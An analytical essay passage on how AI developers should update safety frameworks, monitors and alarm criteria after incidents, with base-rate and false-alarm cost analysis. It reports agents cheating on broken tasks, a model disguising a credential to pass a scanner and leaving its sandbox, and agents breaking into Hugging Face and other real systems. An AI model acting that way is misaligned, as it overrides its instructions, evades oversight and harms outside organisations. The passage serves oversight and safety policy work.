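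Removing the shared store would stop the message board whatever the agents' motives. Besides isolating its sandboxes more tightly, OpenAI has designed its networks so that one compromised system does not provide a route to the internet. A developer can also remove the condition, as OpenAI is trying to do by rewarding models in training for stopping safely when a task is broken. Removing the store has a drawback, because agents had access to it for a good reason. A new shared service could also bring the hazard back, which is why Carlucci and colleagues want developers to keep checking that their controls still work. And if a developer removes only the store, its models will remain as inclined to cheat as before.

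A developer can respond at several levels at once. For this incident, separating the runs is the obvious first step, because it works even if the explanation of the agents' behaviour turns out to be wrong. The main new criterion probably belongs at the level of impossible tasks, because METR's account of the mechanism and Anthropic's separate incidents both support it. A check for messages in the store is useful only while agents still share a store.

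### The dispute over patching

In a post about long-running models published on 20 July, OpenAI defended learning from failures in use. The model that posted to GitHub had also disguised a credential to get it past an automated scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on what it had done. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, added a monitor that could pause its work, and made its sessions easier for users to inspect. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reported that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, and argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

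Mowshowitz approved of the pause and of the new safeguards as one layer of defence, but doubted that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz thought that learning from failures works if the developer uses them to find the underlying fault, but is dangerous if it uses them to "patch the marginal issue over and over". Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that the model had simply forgotten it was not supposed to leave its sandbox. The model prioritised finishing its task over following its instructions, and a monitor that catches its attempts doesn't change that. OpenAI also hadn't explained why its earlier safeguards detected the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new ones would catch behaviour that nobody had thought of.

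The two positions are closer than they sound. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself wrote that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and that its priority was techniques that work against unforeseen kinds of misalignment. Some of its July changes also went beyond narrow patches. The new monitor examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and assesses where it is heading, so it can catch a plan whose individual steps all look acceptable. The two sides still disagree about whether fixes made after particular failures together make a model safer in new situations.

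OpenAI's main test cannot settle that. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, missing only minor ones. The test measures how well the safeguards catch attempts, not how often the model makes them, and it covers only situations OpenAI already knew about.

A better test would count how often a model attempts unauthorised actions, including any that safeguards block, in situations unlike those that prompted a fix. Someone who had not worked on the fixes would need to choose the situations. If attempts became rarer in both the new and the familiar situations, the fixes would be addressing a common cause, but if they became rarer only in the familiar ones, Mowshowitz would be right. The test would have to count actions and not just what models write in their reasoning, because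 training against bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it, another risk that Mowshowitz raised.

The evidence so far is mixed. Astra improved on its predecessor on the test modelled on the break-in and, to a lesser extent, in the broad simulation of coding work, which suggests that some of the improvement carried over. But OpenAI had changed much else between the two models. Another result favours Mowshowitz. In an evaluation OpenAI wrote after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. That reduction comes from the surrounding software and instructions, though, and OpenAI had run its July hacking evaluations without them.

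The timing also counts against OpenAI's confidence. OpenAI had begun restoring access to the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so that model probably already had its new monitor when other agents, in evaluations with no such monitor, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had learned that persistent models look for ways out of their sandboxes, but had applied the lesson mainly to the model in which it had seen this behavior. The attack doesn't show that the fixes failed, since they were not in use where it happened, but it does show that a company can respond well to one incident and still be exposed to a similar one elsewhere.

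### Criteria too general to enforce

A developer that accepts this criticism can make the opposite mistake and write a criterion such as "the model must remain under human control". No one would object to that criterion, but it is too vague to determine whether a given run had broken it.

Carlucci and colleagues found that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice both require developers to address loss of control, but that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply it to temporary departures from intended behaviour. The Hugging Face incident would count only under the second meaning.

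Their own definition is easier to use. Inside a company, they say, control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. A developer can test this by running an unannounced, harmless exercise and timing how long staff take to stop it. But one of their constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities "at all times", and the two have no common scale. To make this constraint enforceable, a developer would have to specify which safeguards go with which test results.

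A general criterion also needs someone to enforce it. Carlucci and colleagues examined developers' published frameworks and the relevant laws but could not find who was responsible for several important actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system. Developers may have named someone internally. If they haven't, the run continues while staff argue about whether a broad rule applies and who should decide.

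One easy check is to have two people separately decide which of the same 20 transcripts meet the criterion. If the criterion is "agents must respect the spirit of their task", one reviewer may flag every agent that looks for a shortcut, and the other only those that break into something. They should agree on nearly every transcript if the criterion is "an agent read data that another run had written". If the reviewers often disagree, the developer can keep the general statement as its aim but needs a narrower criterion for raising the alarm.

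## When the threat model itself has to change

The criteria discussed so far take the developer's threat model as given. Sometimes an incident requires changing the threat model itself, because the safety framework has no category for the danger or applies its safeguards at the wrong stage of a model's lifecycle. Such a change takes longer than adjusting an alert. It also gives the developer a chance to drop a promise that has become inconvenient, so outsiders need a way to judge whether a revision reflects something the developer has learned.

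### What three developers changed

Anthropic records its reasons for each revision in a changelog at the end of its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly give theirs in announcements, such as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Version | Added | Removed, merged or relaxed | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Capability levels with required safeguards; a pause if the safeguards are not ready | | |
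| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Threshold for self-replication, now only a prompt for more testing; fixed tests; three-month limit between full assessments, now six | Experience |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; public safety goals; a category for sabotage by AI | Pause commitment; higher safety levels; nuclear and radiological risks; one of two research thresholds | Experience, competition, lack of regulation |
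| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | New powers for its oversight trust | Wording of two thresholds; number of staff who see unredacted reports | Problems found in discussion |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy | | |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Five tests for tracking a danger; a category for AI self-improvement; Research Categories | Persuasion; thresholds for autonomy and for nuclear and radiological risks; two of four risk levels | New capabilities, faster releases, experience |
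| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 2026 | Safeguards throughout training | | An incident, new capabilities |
| Google DeepMind 1, May 2024 | Critical levels, mainly for misuse | | |
| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Levels for deceptive reasoning | | Expert advice, experience |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; misalignment in models that speed up AI research; sharper definitions of the critical levels | | Research, experience |
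| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked levels for less extreme risks | | Earlier warning |

OpenAI's planned rewrite is the only one of these revisions that a developer has attributed to an incident, and OpenAI also cited Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic has not cited an incident as a reason for any of its eight revisions.

Before 2026 there were few serious incidents to learn from, at least in public. Frameworks also cover harm on a scale that AI has not yet caused. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that waited for such an incident before revising its framework would revise it far too late.

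An existing framework may also cover the incident. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, about two weeks before the company found that its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December, although in between it had changed its test environments, monitoring and risk rating. It may not have needed to change the policy, because version 3.0 had already added a category for sabotage by misaligned models.

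OpenAI had anticipated its July break-in even more closely. Since April 2025, its framework had described a model that could get past sandboxes and monitoring. But the safeguards against misaligned models applied to large-scale internal deployment, and the agents got out during testing.

The rewrite should address this. OpenAI has promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dates from 2023. The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI used the April 2025 version when it rated Astra as Critical in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protections after release, so it may preview the new framework.

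Google DeepMind began to address internal use without an incident prompting it. In September 2025, about ten months before the break-in, Flynn and colleagues announced that the company would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. They were concerned that such models might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A developer can evidently add a plausible path to harm to its threat model by thinking ahead, though nobody has shown that these reviews would have stopped an incident like OpenAI's.

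### Thresholds that proved ambiguous

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0, it admitted that its capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by pointing to a model that had clearly crossed a threshold. Some models had clearly come close to one, but nobody could tell whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is different from helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. In these cases the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.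 That protects its users and the public, but uncertainty is a weak argument for asking anyone else to do the same.

The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and has changed it four times since.

1. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would meet the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.
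2. In February 2026 it dropped the lower one and defined the higher one as squeezing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
3. In April 2026 it reworded the threshold to match its intentions better.
4. In July 2026 it dealt with the case in which AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate.

Suppose AI capabilities have been rising by 10 points a year on some scale. Other sources of progress have since weakened, so the rate would now be 5 without AI tools, but the tools double it back to 10. AI is responsible for half of all progress, yet the overall rate is unchanged. Under the revised July wording, this does not count as dramatic acceleration. The rate would have to reach 20 points a year, and automation would have to plausibly explain much of the rise.

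Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that accelerates itself, and a steady rate doesn't indicate that. The change is defensible, but the definition now depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. A model that could replace the company's whole research staff would still meet the other half of the threshold.

Anthropic found this flaw by discussing a hypothetical case, which takes little effort. Any developer can test a proposed threshold in a similar way, by inventing five situations that are hard to judge and asking several colleagues separately whether each one meets the threshold.

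### OpenAI's five tests for a danger

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a rule for deciding which dangers get thresholds at all. A danger has to pass five tests.

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would lead to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that evaluations can closely track the potential for harm.
- It is severe, by the definition given above.
- It is net new, meaning that people could not cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
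- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these tests and moved it out of the framework. It now handles persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that much of the response to persuasive AI has to come from society but did not think this excused OpenAI. The old Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and such a model would be dangerous whether or not the framework covered it.

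Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, citing its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. The two companies moved in opposite directions on closely related dangers, and neither cited an incident as its reason. The tests may explain part of the difference. Persuasion usually works gradually and people can sometimes undo its effects, so it is likely to do badly on the fifth test even if the evidence on the others is strong.

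OpenAI has since returned to the subject for legal reasons. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the European Union's code of practice lists among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

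The five tests also limit how much one incident can change. Two of OpenAI's Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, describe much of what happened in July. The break-in gave stronger evidence that these dangers are plausible, since a model actually got past its controls. It also helped make them measurable, because OpenAI later built its honeypot test. But the damage fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe. To give these dangers their own thresholds, OpenAI would have to argue from what a more capable model could do in the same position, and the incident is only a starting point for that argument.

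### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company launched that it was treating as High in cybersecurity. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against the model's own misalignment, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out.

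OpenAI sets out this rule in a table, with the risks of High capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. One of the risks is a model that gets past sandboxes and monitoring, which OpenAI lists "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but the safeguards column has no condition about autonomy.

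The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Both readings have support in the text. The Midas Project can point to the safeguards column, where the condition is missing. OpenAI can answer that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it, and that the misalignment safeguards most naturally address the risk that mentions autonomy. However, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in any tracked category. Taken literally, that covers GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High in two categories, including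 biology. But this entry is under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI may not yet have committed to it.

OpenAI's reading also depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to assess. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's framework allows it to assume a cautious upper estimate of autonomy when a model may be hiding its ability. Had it done so, it would probably have applied the safeguards, and the dispute over the wording would not have mattered.

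OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. The dispute matters because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. The state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

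The July incident did not settle the original dispute, but OpenAI could no longer rely on its February argument for the models involved. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

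But those models were different and more capable, so their behaviour is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. The safeguards also apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a hacking evaluation is not a deployment. So even if The Midas Project was right about the wording in February, that wording might not cover what happened in July. Johnston noticed a similar problem in the Critical threshold, which requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels". It is unclear whether the flaws used in July would qualify.

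OpenAI could fix the clause by putting the condition next to the safeguard, naming the test that decides whether the condition is met, and stating what happens if the test is inconclusive. With invented figures, the clause might read: "Any model rated High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards before it runs more than 1,000 internal tasks a day, including evaluations, unless it fails every task in the week-long autonomy set." People could still dispute the figures, but they could agree on whether OpenAI had complied.

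### What obliges a developer to look again

The European code has the clearest trigger. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Serious incidents and near misses can provide those grounds, including those involving another company's similar models. The developer must then examine both the framework's adequacy and its own compliance, and explain any changes it makes. "Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard of evidence, which suits a single incident. Under this rule, OpenAI's disclosure in July could have given every other signatory with similar models a reason to examine its own framework.

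California relies more on scheduled reviews. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The annual review is due whatever the evidence, so a developer cannot avoid it by denying that an incident was important. But if an incident happens a month after the last review, the law would allow the developer to wait eleven months before the next one.

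The companies' own rules leave more to their judgement. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and decides for itself what is significant. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a section on managing changes, which covers how OpenAI updates, approves and assesses the document.

Anthropic has two precise triggers for publishing a new risk analysis between its regular reports, but they concern new models more than new incidents. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models do, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish. An incident with an internal model could lead to such a finding. An incident with a model already on sale, however surprising, would trigger neither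 and would have to wait for the next regular report, due within six months.

None of the companies' triggers is written specifically for incidents that the indicators failed to flag. A developer could add such a trigger fairly easily by requiring a written review within, say, 30 days of any serious incident of this kind. Reviewers would determine which part of the warning system failed and whether the threat model had included that path to harm. They would often conclude that the framework can stay as it is. Recording that decision is still useful, because if a similar incident happens later, people can check whether the reasoning was sound.

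Someone also has to approve the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. This makes it harder for one team to rewrite a rule that constrains it. But the people who propose changes also decide whether to go ahead with a model, so the arrangement protects less when the whole company would benefit from a weaker rule.

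### The argument over loosening commitments

As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy drops this language and turns the most demanding security standards, meant to stop states from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

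Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, set out both sides of the case in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They worry most that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a believable signal of danger. A report that calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would have much less effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

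People disagree about how binding the old promise was. It always had an exception for competition, which Anthropic widened over time. In 2023 the exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. By the second version, it applied if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe they were binding. A reader commenting on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but never of following it only if others did the same. The reader considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

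The best argument for the rewrite is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop work, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. An ambiguous threshold makes this easy, since some evidence will always support that conclusion. Williams and Freund report that this argument was part of the justification for version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led its development, also argued in a blog post that the highest security standards are not currently possible. A company that knows it won't keep a promise may do less damage by withdrawing it openly than by finding reasons why it never applies.

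Some evidence also suggests that achievable criteria work better. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, a requirement it managed to meet. But it had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and came to believe that some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible without collective action.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which cover internal models and explain why the company goes ahead. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

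Their conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic's reasons do not all support the same change. Discovering that a threshold is ambiguous is a reason to rewrite it, but not to remove the consequence of crossing it, because a clearer threshold could have had the same consequence. Competition is a reason to remove the consequence, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are. When a developer gives both reasons at once, critics can accept that it learned something about measurement without accepting that this justified dropping the pause.

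Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause is evidence against the fear that a company will never stop once it has no obligation to. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, and a written criterion would give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

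### Telling a learned revision from a convenient one

A revision can be both learned and convenient, so a single suspicious sign proves little. Outsiders can still check several things.

The reason for a change should concern the rule being changed. In 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments because it had found that teams were running frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic later removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, from version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why. Five months after that version, the company discovered that its models had broken into real organisations. The break-ins do not show that the removal was wrong, because they were far from catastrophic and the old policy had listed cyber operations only as something to assess. But because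 Anthropic gave no reason for the removal, nobody can check whether the incidents undermined its reasoning.

Timing is another clue. A rule change is more reassuring if the developer makes it well before the rule would constrain its work. Anthropic restructured its policy before reaching the levels it thought it could not handle alone, though it also expected those levels to come. The timing was worse in May 2025, when Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, into force. That same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions and much less from an employee stealing the model. This may well be right, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had published it a year earlier. OpenAI's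 clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same weakness, because OpenAI released it with the model it exempted.

When a developer drops a rule, something else should also do that rule's job. OpenAI named other policies that would deal with persuasion, so outsiders can check whether they do. Under its old threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had promised to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends that the industry make such a case, although Williams and Freund expect its Risk Reports to contain some of the same analysis. Readers can compare the old promise with what replaced it to see what has been lost.

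The direction of a series of changes can reveal a bias that a single change cannot. If experience were equally likely to show that a rule was too strict or too loose, six changes in a row would all loosen the rules only about 1 time in 64. That assumption is crude, because a cautious company may deliberately start with strict rules and relax them as it learns. Anthropic's second version added a threshold and new reports while relaxing the testing rules. The security changes are more worrying, because Anthropic relaxed some security commitment in October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026. Three changes are too few to prove a bias, but a fourth in the same direction would deserve more scrutiny than it would on its own.

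All of these checks require access to the old rules. Anthropic is a good example of how to provide it. It posts recent versions of its policy with marked-up copies that show every change, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of safety goals that it has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to find ways around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and reported in October that it had met it. Readers can use the February wording to check whether Anthropic quietly made the goal easier.

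## Counting the false alarms a new criterion will bring

After its break-ins, Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have stopped them. One set, the cyber classifiers that keep customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested them on. They would have reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions for each exercise describe an attack. But they would presumably block most harmless hacking exercises too, and Anthropic leaves them out of these evaluations because they flag so much.

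Besides asking whether a criterion would have caught the incident, a developer needs to ask how often the criterion will go off when nothing is wrong. Otherwise the developer might choose these classifiers and halt its own testing. People easily forget to ask about false alarms, and psychologists have studied a closely related mistake for over fifty years.

### Why people ignore base rates

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 171 people short descriptions of men who were either engineers or lawyers. They told one group that the descriptions came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, people correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% or 70%, depending on their group. After reading descriptions, the two groups gave average answers of 50% and 55%, although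 the base rates should have kept them much further apart.

One description was written to give no clue to the person's profession. It said that Dick was 30, married, highly able and liked by his colleagues. People should therefore have answered with their group's base rate, 30% or 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. This error is called base-rate neglect. An incident report can easily lead to it, because the report contains hundreds of details about one run and usually none about the runs in which nothing happened.

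The mistake also occurs when the evidence is good. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) describes a problem given to students, in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The witness names colours correctly 80% of the time, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green and the rest are blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green cabs green, but would also call 17 of the 85 blue cabs green. The chance that the cab was green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, whereas the students' median answer was 80%.

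Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant, and use them when they seem causally relevant to the case. Bar-Hillel also describes an earlier experiment in which Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem and people answered without noticing it was missing. Investigators who study only the incident are in a similar position, because they can establish that a sign was present without learning how often it appears in harmless runs or how many harmless runs there are for each incident.

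People use base rates better when they can see where the numbers come from. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argued that the random drawing of descriptions is crucial to how people understand the engineer problem. According to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, base-rate neglect shrinks considerably when people watch the drawing or do it themselves.

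Stating the figures as whole-number counts, such as 12 cabs out of 29, also helps. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites an estimate that about 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given counts. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 39% with counts. Most people still failed, and *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Laying the counts out as a tree diagram may prevent some of this. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 60% of answers were correct when people saw such a tree.

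### Calder's new alarm

Calder, the invented developer, does 100,000 test runs a year and roughly estimates that one run in 200,000 leads to an incident. Suppose the agent in its incident scanned the network before breaking in, and investigators propose an alarm for network scanning. The alarm would flag 90% of real incidents and only 0.5% of harmless runs.

The alarm looks much worse in counts. Over twenty years, Calder would carry out 2 million runs and have ten incidents. The alarm would flag nine of the incidents and about 10,000 harmless runs. That is an average of 0.45 real alarms and 500 false ones a year, so only about 1 alarm in 1,100 would be real. Calder's estimate of the incident rate is very uncertain, but even at the top of the range that fits its records, nearly three incidents a year, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

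Making the alarm more sensitive would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all ten incidents, only 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to about 1 in 560. Nearly all the alarms come from harmless runs, so Calder should put most of its effort into distinguishing harmless scanning from dangerous scanning.

False alarms increase as indicators accumulate. If Calder had ten independent indicators, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the probability that a harmless run would trigger none of them would be 0.995^10, or 95.1%. The other 4.9% of harmless runs, about 4,900 a year, would trigger at least one. Real indicators overlap, because an unusual run tends to look unusual in several ways, so the true figure would lie between 0.5% and 4.9%.

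The benefit to Calder depends on whether the indicators detect the same kind of incident. Suppose it adds a second alarm for the same kind, again with 90% sensitivity, and that the two alarms miss incidents independently. Together they would catch 99% of incidents. The second alarm would catch one extra incident every 22 years and flag almost 500 more harmless runs each year, or about 11,000 for each extra incident caught. An alarm for a kind of incident that Calder cannot detect would be a much better use of the same 500 false alarms.

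### When an alarm is worth acting on

The first alarm could still be worth using, even with about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, 500 alarms take 250 hours a year. At 0.45 incidents caught a year, that is about 556 hours per incident caught, or roughly $56,000 at $100 an hour. An incident costs Calder about $10 million, so the checking is well worth the expense, provided that the person doing it recognises the real alarm when it comes.

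Checking takes little effort, however, compared with other responses. Whether an alarm justifies a particular response depends on the probability p that the alarm is real, the loss C caused by responding, and the loss L that the response would prevent if the alarm is real. Responding causes the loss C whether or not the alarm is real, while doing nothing causes an average loss of p × L. Responding is therefore the better choice when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C / L.

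For Calder, p is about 1 in 1,100 and L is $10 million.

| Response | Cost | Worth it if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds | Justified by this alarm alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour's check | $50 | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |
| Pausing the run | $20,000 | 1 in 500 | No |
| Stopping all testing for a week | $1 million | 1 in 10 | No |

If each incident would cost $1 billion, the threshold for pausing a run would fall to 1 in 50,000. Calder should then pause after every alarm, even though 500 pauses would cost it $10 million a year. L also has to be the loss that the response would avoid. If half the damage is usually done before anyone can pause the run, L is halved and the threshold doubles.

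OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing after its most severe alerts sets a very low threshold. Staff must pause if they cannot rule out a breach, even if they think one is unlikely. That makes sense when a pause does much less harm than a breach. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity, so a dangerous run might continue for about an hour.

But such a rule would be ruinous if it applied to raw alarms like Calder's. OpenAI applies it only after several stages of screening.

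### Screening in stages

Suppose Calder adds an automated reviewer that reads each flagged run in full. It forwards 90% of the real incidents it sees and 2% of the harmless runs.

| | Harmless runs left per year | Incidents left per year | Chance that a run is an incident | Most that Calder should spend on each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 200,000 | $50 |
| After the alarm | 500 | 0.45 | 1 in 1,100 | $9,000 |
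| After the reviewer | 10 | 0.405 | 1 in 26 | $390,000 |

The last column is p × L. Pausing a run, which costs $20,000, was a mistake after the alarm alone but is clearly worthwhile once the reviewer has agreed. People now have ten false alarms a year to deal with, few enough for Calder to have someone spend days on each.

Each stage raises the base rate for the next, so two mediocre tests in sequence can produce fewer false alarms than one good test. But using two stages lowers sensitivity, because both have to flag an incident. Calder now catches 81% of incidents (90% of 90%) instead of 90%. The first stage should therefore test for something that almost every incident must involve, even if many harmless runs involve it too.

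In its widest search for more break-ins, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, because an agent can hardly break into an outside system without leaving such a sign. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

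Those four incidents involved seven runs, so the share of affected transcripts rose from about 1 in 69 million overall to only about 1 in 1.3 million among those the first stage passed on. If the second stage had wrongly flagged even 0.5% of what it read, people would have had to check 46,000 transcripts, which would have taken 23,000 hours at half an hour each. A search on this scale needs either a second stage with a far lower false-alarm rate than Calder's alarm or a third stage.

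The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that detects only 40% of incidents would still find all four about 2.5% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like. The first stage discarded every transcript without signs of internet access, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of harm.

Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations for biological misuse was much more selective. The Next Web reported that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk out of 133 million exchanges. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would have produced 665,000 flags. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of the flagged transcripts, and 62 remained after the company set aside these and other deliberate tests. Checking who wrote a conversation takes almost no effort, and here it removed about 95% of the flags.

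Staged monitoring of live activity takes more computing, because the first stage runs continuously. OpenAI's detectors check every token. If a detector wrongly flagged one token in a million, independently each time, a run of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so the later stages have many false flags to discard. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% computing overhead, though this varies substantially between workloads.

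If Calder spent $5 million a year on computing for its tests, the same overhead would cost it $1 million, forty times the $25,000 it would pay people to check 500 alarms. With 90% sensitivity, the system would prevent about $4.5 million in losses a year at Calder's estimated incident rate, so it would be worth buying, but it would not be worth buying if the true rate were a fifth of that estimate.

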